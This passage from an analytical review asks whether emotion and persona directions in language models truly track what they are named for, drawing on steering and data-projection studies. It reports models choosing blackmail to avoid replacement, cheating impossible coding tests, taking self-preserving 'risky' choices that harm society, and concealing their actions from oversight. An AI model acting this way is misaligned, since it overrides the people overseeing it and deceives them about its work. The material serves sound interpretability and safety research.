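Anthropic first checked its directions on a large collection of documents and found that each direction responded most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion. Such passages may be full of emotional language, so the researchers also used prompts that differed only in a number. In one example, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice. The researchers varied the dose and measured the projections just before the model began its reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the projection onto "afraid" rose and the projection onto "calm" fell.

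This is an unusually clean out-of-context test. The prompts contain no emotion word, and a medical question to an assistant is very different from a short story. The prompts keep the same tone and topic, and their lengths differ by at most a digit. The researchers set the dose, so no judge has to decide how frightening each prompt is. Anthropic doesn't report writing down a prediction in advance, but few people would have expected "afraid" to fall as the dose became lethal.

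The fall in "calm" is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the recipe subtracts the mean over all emotions, the 171 vectors add up to zero before any rescaling. For any change **d** in the activations,

$$\sum_{e=1}^{171} \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}_e = 0$$

If "afraid" rises, other emotions must fall by the same total amount. The fall in "calm" is reassuring, but it and the rise in "afraid" are not independent confirmations.

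Anthropic also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that another system is about to replace Alex and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The "desperate" direction became active while the model read the executive's pleading messages. It became active again while the model reasoned about its own position, and spiked as the model noted how little time was left and decided on blackmail. The direction's activity returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

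An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the early version's rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

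The second set of scenarios gave the model programming tasks with requirements it could not honestly meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" projection started low, rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

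The extraction stories were not about blackmail or software tests, and whether a model blackmails someone does not depend on the definition of desperation. These experiments therefore come closer to predictive validity than any score for how desperate the text sounds. The projections in the blackmail scenario are weaker evidence than those in the Tylenol prompts, because the emails themselves sound desperate. The steering results avoid this problem because the researchers can give the model the same emails with and without the added direction.

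### "Afraid" or "detects danger"?

The Tylenol test shows that the direction responds to more than frightened language, but it doesn't establish that "afraid" is the right label, because a direction that tracked only danger would also rise with the dose.

The timing of the measurement allows another explanation. According to Anthropic, the directions mainly encode the emotional content relevant to the model's current or upcoming output, and can follow a fictional character's emotions as well as the assistant's. A lethal dose calls for an urgent reply, so activation along the direction may have risen because the model was about to write alarmed sentences. The measurement would then reflect the tone of the upcoming answer, even though the researchers had kept that tone out of the question.

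Prompts that involve fear without danger, or danger without fear, would help show whether "afraid" or "detects danger" is the better name for the direction. For example, someone with a phobia who meets a harmless house spider is afraid but safe, while a family sleeping through a carbon monoxide leak is in danger but unafraid. The spider prompt should produce the higher projection if "afraid" is the better name, and the leak prompt should if "detects danger" is better. To rule out the possibility that the direction responds to large numbers, the researcher could add prompts in which a larger number means more safety, such as the distance to a fire.

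Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, makes a similar objection to the whole set of emotion directions. On this view, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. Emotion directions capture some of these features because people describe situations in emotional terms. Steering with "desperate" would then work by pushing the model towards "an agent running out of options". The extraction starts from 171 human emotion words, so it can find only what correlates with them.

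Peiris draws on Anthropic's own findings, including those in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two of them make the emotional names harder to defend. In that model, directions for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and directions for negative emotions reduced them. "Paranoia", an emotional state, had the same restraining effect as "perfectionist", a personality trait, which is easier to explain if both directions make the model treat its situation as one that calls for care. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "desperate" sometimes produced cheating with calm, methodical reasoning, although one would expect the desperation to show if the direction represented it. Steering away from "calm" did produce outbursts in capital letters.

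Neither finding is decisive, since people can also act out of desperation while sounding composed. Another of Peiris's examples seems weaker. While Mythos Preview worked on a proof that could not succeed, "desperate" rose, then fell as "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose and the model presented a wrong answer. Peiris considers this anomalous for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but emotions depend on what someone believes, and people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

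Peiris proposes applying the emotion directions to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, for example by widening a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components without starting from a list of emotion words. If the components for concealment were active while the emotion directions did not respond, the emotion directions would be missing something important for safety. But that wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong name for the direction it labels when that direction does respond.

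The steering results don't settle whether a direction represents an emotion or only detects a situation, because adding a "danger" or "no options left" signal could change a model's decisions just as adding fear or desperation could. Anthropic claims only that these are functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions, and says that the results don't show whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, assess even this limited claim against how emotions work in biological systems. By such a standard, a direction would have to do the various things that fear does to be labelled "afraid", which is much more than rising with a dose. For now, the evidence supports a label like "responds to danger or fear" better than it supports "responds to danger" or "responds to fear" alone.

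### Self-preservation when shutdown is on the table

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the persona-vector method to extract a "self-preservation" direction from three open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They then gave the models 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat such as a superior competitor or a bankrupt owner. Each scenario offers a safe choice, which is lawful but may lead to the system's shutdown, and a risky one, which protects the system but harms society. In one scenario, a medical system can either report a privacy violation in its own training data or delete the evidence.

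Responses had higher projections when the model made the risky choice. A simple classifier using the projections ranked a randomly chosen risky response above a randomly chosen safe one with probability 0.874 for Qwen3-8B, 0.782 for Llama and 0.805 for the DeepSeek version, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is less informative here because Qwen3-8B made the risky choice in only about 8 per cent of cases. A classifier that always answered "safe" would be right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the one using projections.

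The outcome is a choice between two options, so scoring it requires no judge, but the test is otherwise closer to its source than the Tylenol prompts are. The scenarios openly mention shutdown and survival, and the benchmark defines the risky choice as the one that puts self-preservation first. The researchers averaged activations over the model's whole response, including its explanation. A model that chooses to survive will usually explain why its survival matters, so the projection would rise even if the direction tracked only talk of survival. The projection is therefore measured while the model is already stating its decision. A forecast would use the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The researchers computed that projection too, but the increase they report is in the response.

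Their finding doesn't depend on using layer 20 specifically, since layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 gave similar results. They took layer 20 from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, then defended it by showing that the groups of test responses lay further apart there than at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. If they had chosen the layer by this comparison, they would have used the test data twice. The comparison is weak evidence for layer 20 anyway, because activations tend to grow larger in later layers, and the distances between groups grow with them.

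Lu, Fang and colleagues also added sentences to the prompts meant to strengthen self-preservation. One, which described the model after a shutdown as "an inactive, useless entity", raised Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. To confirm that the sentences worked through self-preservation, the researchers checked whether the projections had risen, but only where the model had switched from the safe choice to the risky one. Risky responses have higher projections anyway, so we should expect a rise in those cases whatever caused the switch.

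Steering gave the best evidence for the label, though mainly in one model. Adding twice the vector to Qwen3-8B's activations raised its risky choices from 8.8 to 29.2 per cent, and subtracting twice the vector lowered them to 3.1 per cent. Adding four times the vector gave a rate of 21.5 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of the outputs repeated themselves endlessly. In Llama, adding twice the vector raised the rate only from 3.7 to 4.7 per cent, and in the DeepSeek version from 7.5 to 8.1 per cent. The DeepSeek version's rate without steering varied between two of the paper's experiments, from 6.3 to 7.5 per cent, which is twice the effect of the vector.

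## How does projecting training data onto a direction forecast later behaviour?

A researcher projects a dataset onto a trait direction and predicts how strongly a model trained on that dataset will show the trait, then trains the model to check the prediction. This forecast is made much earlier than the measurement by Lu, Fang and colleagues, who found higher "self-preservation" projections in responses that already stated a choice to survive. The dataset can consist of maths solutions or computer code, and the later questions can be on unrelated subjects, so the forecast can test the label out of context.

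### The procedure

In the steps below, the "original model" is the model before this fine-tuning.

1. Extract the trait direction, and fix both the direction and the layer.
2. Run the original model over each prompt in the dataset followed by its training response, and average the activations over the tokens of the response.
3. Have the original model write its own response to each prompt, and average those activations in the same way.
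4. Project both sets of activations onto the direction and take the mean of each set.
5. Subtract the mean for the model's own responses from the mean for the training responses.
6. Do this for every dataset and rank the datasets by the result.
7. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on each dataset, with the same settings.
8. Ask each fine-tuned model questions unrelated to its training data and score its answers for the trait.
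9. Correlate these scores with the results of step 5 across the datasets.

The number from step 5 is the projection difference. For a dataset *D* it is

$$\Delta P(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i,y_i)-\mathbf{a}(x_i,\hat{y}_i)\right]\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

where *N* is the number of prompts, *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the training response to it, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the original model's own response. **a**(*x*, *y*) is the original model's mean activation over the tokens of response *y* when it follows prompt *x*, and **v** is the trait direction.

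The forecast could also fail for a trait whose score has little room to rise, because even a dataset with a large projection difference might barely change it. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if a model already scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits they chose for AI agents, such as "resourceful", were natural in both models they studied.

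### Why the model's own answers matter

Here is an invented example with a "sycophantic" direction. Dataset A contains maths solutions that go along with a pupil's mistake. Dataset B contains feedback on wedding speeches, which almost any assistant would praise. Dataset C contains dry tax advice that accepts whatever deductions the user wants to claim.

| Dataset | Training responses | Model's own answers | Projection difference |
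|---|---|---|---|
| A (maths) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| B (speeches) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C (tax) | −0.5 | −2.4 | 1.9 |

Training on dataset B should change the model little, because the model already answers requests about wedding speeches much as the responses in B do. A researcher who looked only at raw projections would expect A and B to make the model about equally sycophantic, because their raw projections are almost equal. C has the lowest raw projection because tax advice is unemotional, but it should change the model far more than B.

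There is a mathematical reason to use the model's own answers as the baseline. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights *θ* to raise the probability *p*(*y* | *x*) of each training response. If the responses are samples from the model itself, the adjustments cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

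The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Training on a dataset of the model's own answers therefore doesn't, on average, push the weights in any direction at the start. The dataset's projection difference is also zero on average, though its raw projection could be anything. This argument covers only the first update, and it doesn't prove that a dataset with a large projection difference will change the trait.

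Subtraction keeps any consistent difference in style, as it does when extracting a persona vector. If a terse human wrote dataset A and the model is chatty, the projection difference may include that contrast. A researcher can check this by having the same author write harmless responses to the same prompts and projecting those too.

Taking a mean also loses information. If 5 per cent of a dataset's responses have a difference of 10 and the rest have none, the projection difference is 0.5, the same as for a dataset where every response has a difference of 0.5. The two datasets may not have the same effect on a model.

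Preference training needs a different baseline because each prompt has both a preferred and a rejected response. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test before training which concepts distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones. They find these concepts with sparse autoencoders instead of starting from trait words, so their method extends the idea of screening data but does not test a trait label.

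### Shifts measured after training

Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved along a direction after fine-tuning. This measurement is easy to confuse with the forecast, because both involve fine-tuning, a trait direction and a difference between two projections. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its summary of Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors. According to that summary, Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the shift along a vector after fine-tuning and the trait that the model then expressed. The summary describes projecting training data before fine-tuning as a proposal for flagging suspicious datasets. The correlation is therefore evidence about the shift and doesn't measure the accuracy of the forecast.

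The shift is a weaker test because it is measured after training has changed the model. If training has made a model cruel, its cruel answers will probably raise both the "evil" projection and the judge's score. The correlation then shows that the projection matches the judge's score for a text, which is much weaker evidence than predicting what a model will do.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates two sources of the shift. Let *y*₀ and *y*₁ be the responses of the original and the fine-tuned model to a prompt, and let **a**₀ and **a**₁ be the activations of the two models as they process a response. Then

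$$\mathbf{a}_1(y_1)-\mathbf{a}_0(y_0)=\left[\mathbf{a}_0(y_1)-\mathbf{a}_0(y_0)\right]+\left[\mathbf{a}_1(y_1)-\mathbf{a}_0(y_1)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the changed text, with the original model processing both responses. The second is the effect of the changed weights on the same text. The two effects can differ greatly. The paper measured shifts along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. For one fine-tuned model, the shift was about −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the responses and about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did, so the changed weights seem to account for most of the larger shift. For models fine-tuned in another way, the changed text alone produced shifts of −0.48 to −0.54.

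Using the last token of the prompt keeps the answer's wording out of the projection, but the measurement still isn't a forecast from data. Part of any shift may also be drift, which Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) observed in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* regardless of which trait they trained for.

Interpreting a shift as a change in the trait also assumes that the direction still means the same thing after the weights have changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some support for this, since vectors they extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. But even if a vector still steers the model, the typical projection of neutral text onto it can move, which would look like a change in the trait.

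### Wrong answers in four subjects

Independent replications of the full procedure are hard to find. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest, with twenty datasets of wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model answer each question wrongly, then rewrite the answer three times to make it more wrong. A judge rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels for each subject. For one maths problem whose answer is 108, a solution from the lowest level gives 110 and one from the highest gives 240. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers range from Madrid to the middle of the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers removed the instruction to answer wrongly before training, so the data contained only questions and confident wrong answers.

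Training on these datasets changed how models answered unrelated questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on the maths datasets, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60 per cent at the highest. A wrong sum contains no mention of malice or manipulation, so a trait direction that forecast this result would have passed a demanding test.

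To see whether the traits could be detected before training, the researchers projected all twenty datasets onto eight persona vectors in the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B. Within each subject, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) rose with how wrong the data were. For dishonesty, the median rank correlation between the projection and the data's wrongness was 0.80. The researchers already knew how wrong the data were, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a forecast.

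Across all twenty datasets, projections correlated with later misalignment at 0.78 for machiavellianism, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.05 for dishonesty. The correlation for dishonesty was low because baseline projections differed between subjects. The sports datasets had negative dishonesty projections even when their answers were absurd, just as the tax advice in the invented example had a negative sycophancy projection. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the projection can rank datasets within a subject, but that no single threshold works for all subjects.

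They used raw projections, so their result doesn't show how well the projection difference would have done. If the model's own answers about sports also have low dishonesty projections, subtracting them would bring the four subjects closer to a common scale, and the correlation of 0.05 might rise considerably. It might also stay low, because equally wrong answers in two subjects can cause different amounts of misalignment. One could roughly check this without any new training by using the correct answers that the researchers prepared as controls in each subject.

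The correlation for machiavellianism is the most interesting of the three because cooking times have no obvious connection with manipulating people. It would not be surprising for a dishonesty direction to respond to false answers, since giving one is close to what "dishonest" means. But machiavellianism was one of eight traits, so its correlation could be due to chance. Its vector could also be responding to brazen assertion in general, since the answers become more brazen as they become more absurd.

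### The same false fact taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which brought their measure closer to the projection difference. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to contradict twelve facts it believed, for example by asserting that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union. For one version of the data, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They again removed these instructions before training. Ordinary screening with the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any dataset.

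For at least 11 of the 12 facts, training on the instructed answers produced more misalignment than training on the answers from the coherent false world. A useful forecast should therefore have ranked the instructed answers higher.

For seven of the facts, the researchers projected both versions onto the eight vectors and subtracted the projection of a matching dataset that stated the true fact. Since the model believed the true fact, this baseline is probably close to what its own answers would give. Both versions scored above the baseline on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their projections were similar to each other. The researchers conclude that persona vectors detect falsehood but do not predict misalignment.

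The vectors did slightly better on individual facts. On dishonesty and manipulativeness, the more harmful version had the higher projection for all seven facts, although the margin of error excluded zero for only four facts on dishonesty and three on manipulativeness. On sycophancy, the difference was clear for all seven, at 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that this reflects their instruction to assert the claim, which already requires a compliant attitude. The "evil" vector, whose label best fits the outcome, tended to give the less harmful version the higher projection.

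Before this experiment, the researchers tested their vectors on responses not used for extraction, and the vectors perfectly separated responses that showed the trait from those that suppressed it. Passing this test is evidently weak evidence that a vector can forecast the effects of ordinary-looking data.

### Flawed code

Flawed code is an obvious test case because training on it led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, and because it has a good control. Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code caused much less misalignment when the prompts presented it as material for a security course. A forecast should therefore predict more misalignment from the original version than from the educational one.

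Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made a related forecast for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without using a projection, by computing how the first step of fine-tuning on each dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated prompts. The insecure version changed this preference more than the educational one, by about 7 per cent of the change common to both. Across 75 groups of prompts, the predicted change correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change measured during training.

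Those correlations compare prompts, so they measure how well the method predicts which questions a dataset will affect most. They don't show that it can tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one, and Nadaf's other results suggest that it can't do so reliably. An ordinary chat dataset had a larger first-step effect than insecure code (0.0233 against 0.0192 on a common scale). After training, a judge found 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers misaligned for the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational one, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf notes that the forecast mostly reflects how easily each group of prompts moves under any training.

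Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, also forecast the effects of training on code, though without a trait direction. They averaged the activations at the last token of the training examples, added a multiple of this mean to the original model's activations, and observed how it answered test questions. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses in 40.75 per cent of cases. Training on insecure code raised this to 45.40 per cent, and training on secure code raised it to 47.85 per cent. The forecasts were 44.85 per cent for insecure code and 45.05 per cent for secure code. Both correctly predicted an increase, but they differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to count as predicting which dataset would do more harm. The results also show that insecure code doesn't always produce more misbehaviour than secure code, so a forecast has to be compared with how the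 model behaves after training.

### Why a high correlation can overstate accuracy

Researchers usually choose datasets that differ a great deal, such as a normal, a mildly bad and a very bad version of the same material. This makes an effect easier to see, but it also raises the correlation. Suppose the trait score after training equals *β* times the projection difference plus an error with standard deviation *ε*, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the projection differences among the datasets. The correlation is then

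$$r=\frac{\beta\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

With *β* = 1, *σ* = 2 and *ε* = 0.97, the correlation is 0.90. If a company screens ordinary datasets that differ much less from one another, with *σ* = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.46. The direction predicts behaviour as accurately as before, but the differences between datasets are now small compared with the error.

A correlation of 0.78 across twenty independent datasets would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The twenty datasets of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are not independent, because they are five versions of the material for each of four subjects. As evidence about a fifth subject, they are closer to four cases than to twenty. Misalignment and several of the projections also both rise with wrongness, so any measure of wrongness would correlate with misalignment to some extent.

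A forecast can also look more accurate than it is if researchers choose its settings after seeing the results. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. If "best" means nearest to the outcome, nobody could have made that choice before training. If it means the largest rise, the method could never predict a fall, because a strength of 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. One of their four main forecasts for Qwen3-14B wrongly predicted a rise. The model named New York City as its favourite place 75.8 per cent of the time before training and 3.4 per cent after, against a forecast of 83.0 per cent. The forecast for pandas was close (25.8 per cent against an actual 30.0), while the one for Ronald Reagan was in the right direction but far too low (22.0 against 98.4).

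Even an accurate ranking doesn't determine which datasets to reject. Suppose a screen catches 80 per cent of harmful datasets and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless ones. If half of the datasets in an experiment are harmful, four out of five flagged datasets will be harmful. If only one in fifty is harmful, as might be true of a company's ordinary data, only about one in thirteen flagged datasets will be harmful.

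Testing a forecast on datasets and models that played no part in its design avoids several of these problems. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a forecaster that uses the text of the training data and no trait direction. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. They counted a failure as having emerged only if it rose more than it typically did after harmless fine-tuning of the same model. They set aside the five most capable models and some of the datasets, then fitted the forecaster to the rest. On unseen combinations of model and dataset, the forecaster had a 0.801 probability of ranking a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how the models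 behave in conversation. Researchers could test a trait direction the same way by fixing its layer and threshold on one group of datasets, then ranking another group by projection difference.

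## Would the forecast be as good without the named direction?

Suppose a researcher fixes a "sycophantic" direction and its layer in advance, ranks new datasets by projection difference, and gets the order right. This supports the label only if the researcher couldn't have done as well without the direction. A forecast of no rain in Cairo is nearly always right, but anyone who knows how rarely it rains there could make it. Meteorologists therefore judge a forecast by how much it improves on the local average, and forecasts made with a trait direction need a similar baseline.

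Comparing two correlations isn't quite enough, because two forecasts can be equally accurate for the same reason or for different reasons. Let *x* be the forecast from the trait direction, *z* a rival forecast and *y* the outcome. The correlation between *x* and *y* that remains after allowing for *z* is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{zy}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{zy}^2)}}$$

If the direction's forecast correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and the rival's at 0.58, the direction looks slightly better, but how much it adds depends on how strongly the two forecasts correlate with each other. If they correlate at 0.9, the direction's partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for the rival, is only 0.22. If they correlate at 0.2, it is 0.61, and the direction contributes a good deal that the rival doesn't.

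### Drift and neutral data

Hunter and colleagues provide several such rivals. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy and caring about animals, and three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time by one of four methods: a system prompt asking for the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning with the judge's score for the trait as the reward. They then scored the altered model on all 24 traits.

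Spillover is the change in a trait that the fine-tuning did not target. For example, fine-tuning the models to claim sentience raised their self-preservation by 1.10 on average. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of that trait's scores, after a transformation that stretches the differences near 0 and 100.

The drift forecast for fine-tuning is simple. To predict how training on trait *A* will change trait *B*, it takes the average change in *B* when the same model was trained on other traits:

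$$\hat{S}(A\to B)=\operatorname{mean}_{A'\neq A,\,B}\;S(A'\to B)$$

This forecast ignores what *A* is, yet its rank correlation with the measured spillover was 0.58. Whichever trait the researchers targeted, Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user (−0.99), claim sentience more (+0.72) and comply with more harmful requests (+0.56). Much of this drift looks like a return to the base model. Across the 24 traits, the model's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the assistant, and at 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale.

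Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral data, which they built the same way but without targeting any trait. Predicting that every fine-tuning run would have the same effects as the neutral data gave a correlation of 0.34.

These baselines matter most when a researcher compares traits. If eight persona vectors correctly predict which of eight traits will rise most after training on a dataset, they may succeed partly because some traits would have risen after any training.

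The procedure with projection differences ranks datasets for a single trait, and drift doesn't help with that. The drift forecast leaves out the run it is forecasting, so for one trait in one model, the larger a dataset's effect, the lower its forecast. All of the 0.58 comes from differences between traits and between models.

But drift can vary in size from one dataset to another. In the propensity study, spillover was larger when the targeted trait had moved further (a rank correlation of 0.45). A dataset whose responses are very unlike the model's own may change the model more in every respect and also have a larger projection difference on almost any direction. A researcher can check for this by using the length of the whole difference in activations as a rival forecast.

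A projection difference could also forecast well because it reflects which model wrote the training responses. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models had written without any instruction to show a trait. Llama's traits moved towards the author's when the author was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but with Nemotron the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Giving the author model the trait questionnaire might therefore forecast the changes just as accurately.

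### One axis in every fine-tuned model

In an appendix to the propensity study, Hunter and colleagues used an earlier version of the data to fine-tune Qwen3-8B-Base separately on each of 24 traits, then measured how the average activation at layer 31 moved on 50 neutral prompts. A single shared axis accounted for 52 per cent of the length of these shifts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, including pairs for traits that behave as opposites. Even after the researchers removed the shared axis, the shifts for opposite traits pointed no further apart than random pairs did.

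Suppose a shift has a length of 10 and a component of 5.2 along the shared axis, and an "evil" direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that axis. The shared component alone would then add 2.6 to the "evil" projection, whatever the training was about. This is a problem for shifts measured after training, but not directly for projection differences, which are computed from the original model alone.

Some evidence suggests that a named direction can carry information that drift does not. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how far fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had moved back towards the base model and how far they had moved along a "misalignment persona" direction. With LoRA, broad misalignment was associated with movement along the persona direction and not with a general return to the base model. Under full fine-tuning, the models derived from the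 assistant version moved slightly against the direction whatever the data, by 0.073 on average for insecure code and 0.065 for secure code. So the direction distinguished the datasets under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. These measurements were again made after training.

Hunter and colleagues did not project any training data onto a persona vector. Their correlations are baselines that such a projection would have to improve on, and they don't rule out that it could.

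### Using the trait word without the direction

Some of the other forecasts in the propensity study do use the trait's name or description, so they are alternatives to the direction but still rely on the label. The simplest is to ask the model for the trait in a system prompt and see which other traits change. This predicted the spillover from fine-tuning at 0.58, the same as drift. Since a persona vector comes from responses to such prompts, a researcher should want it to predict better than the prompts alone. If it doesn't, the forecast shows that the model's reaction to the trait word resembles the effect of training, which is interesting but can be shown without a direction.

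Example answers in the prompt predicted well for the base model (0.67) but badly for the assistant version (0.16). The best predictor, at 0.71, was the spillover from the same fine-tuning in the other two models. It is useful to a company that has already tried a dataset on a smaller model, but it requires training on the data first.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the spillover from the trait definitions, test questions and scoring rubrics, without seeing any results. Its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on which theory of generalisation the researchers told it to assume, and it did about as well with no theory as with the best one. One of the theories was that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover is proportional to how closely they align. This is the nearest the study came to testing trait directions, but Claude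 had no activations to work with, so the result depends on its guesses about the geometry. The models' forecasts of their own changes reached only 0.24, and a forecast based on how similar traits go together in people reached 0.32.

All these figures come from one training run per combination of trait, method and model. They also rely on one judge, although a second judge's scores for 1,200 responses correlated with the first's at 0.92. The example answers never show one trait alone, so some of the apparent spillover may be the model learning something in its data. A projection of that data might detect this where a forecast from the trait's name would not.

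### From one subject to another

A direction may also forecast behaviour on unrelated questions simply because a model's rate of bad answers in the subject it trained on largely determines its rate in other subjects, as Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They fine-tuned five models from four families to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as cooking or home repairs. They varied the learning rate for all five models. For one model, they also varied the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings.

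For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions would give them to about 54 per cent of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions, the forecast for home repairs would be about 31 per cent.

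Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line as a forecast by fitting it to four of the models and predicting the fifth. They report an R² for each test, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average every time. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe answers had a negative R². The lowest, −6.81, was for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the rates varied so little that even a moderate error makes R² very negative.

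Sycophancy may have been easier to forecast. Its training questions typically open with a user stating a mistaken belief, and the questions for the other subjects came from the same source. Training on one subject raised the rate of sycophancy in the others almost as much as in the trained subject, and Mukherjee and colleagues remark that the model behaves on the new subjects as if it had trained on them.

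This method needs the rate of bad answers after training, so it can't screen data beforehand. But it suggests how a projection difference could forecast well without detecting a general trait. The projection might only measure how unsafe the medical answers are. That would predict how unsafe the model becomes in medicine, and the line would then predict how unsafe it becomes in home repairs. A more demanding test would compare models with the same rate of bad answers in medicine and check whether the projection difference of their training data still forecasts their rates elsewhere.

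The study also shows a limit on any forecast that uses the training data alone. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models trained only in the first three layers with models trained only in the last three, matching them on training subject, amount of data and the rate of unsafe answers in that subject. When that rate was at least 50 per cent, the rate of unsafe answers in other subjects was typically 28 percentage points lower in the models trained in the last three layers. A projection of the training data onto an "unsafe" direction would give nearly the same value for both groups, and so would any rival forecast computed from the same data.

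### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to predict which questions will draw harmful answers from a model that has become misaligned. They took 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully, ran each one through the original model, and recorded the activation at the question's last token. They also computed the mean activation for the prompts in the training data. They defined the distance between the two as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

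Questions closer to the training prompts drew more harmful answers after training. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and the judge's "evil" score was −0.73. Before training, it was −0.07 for the same models, so the nearby questions had not already been drawing much worse answers.

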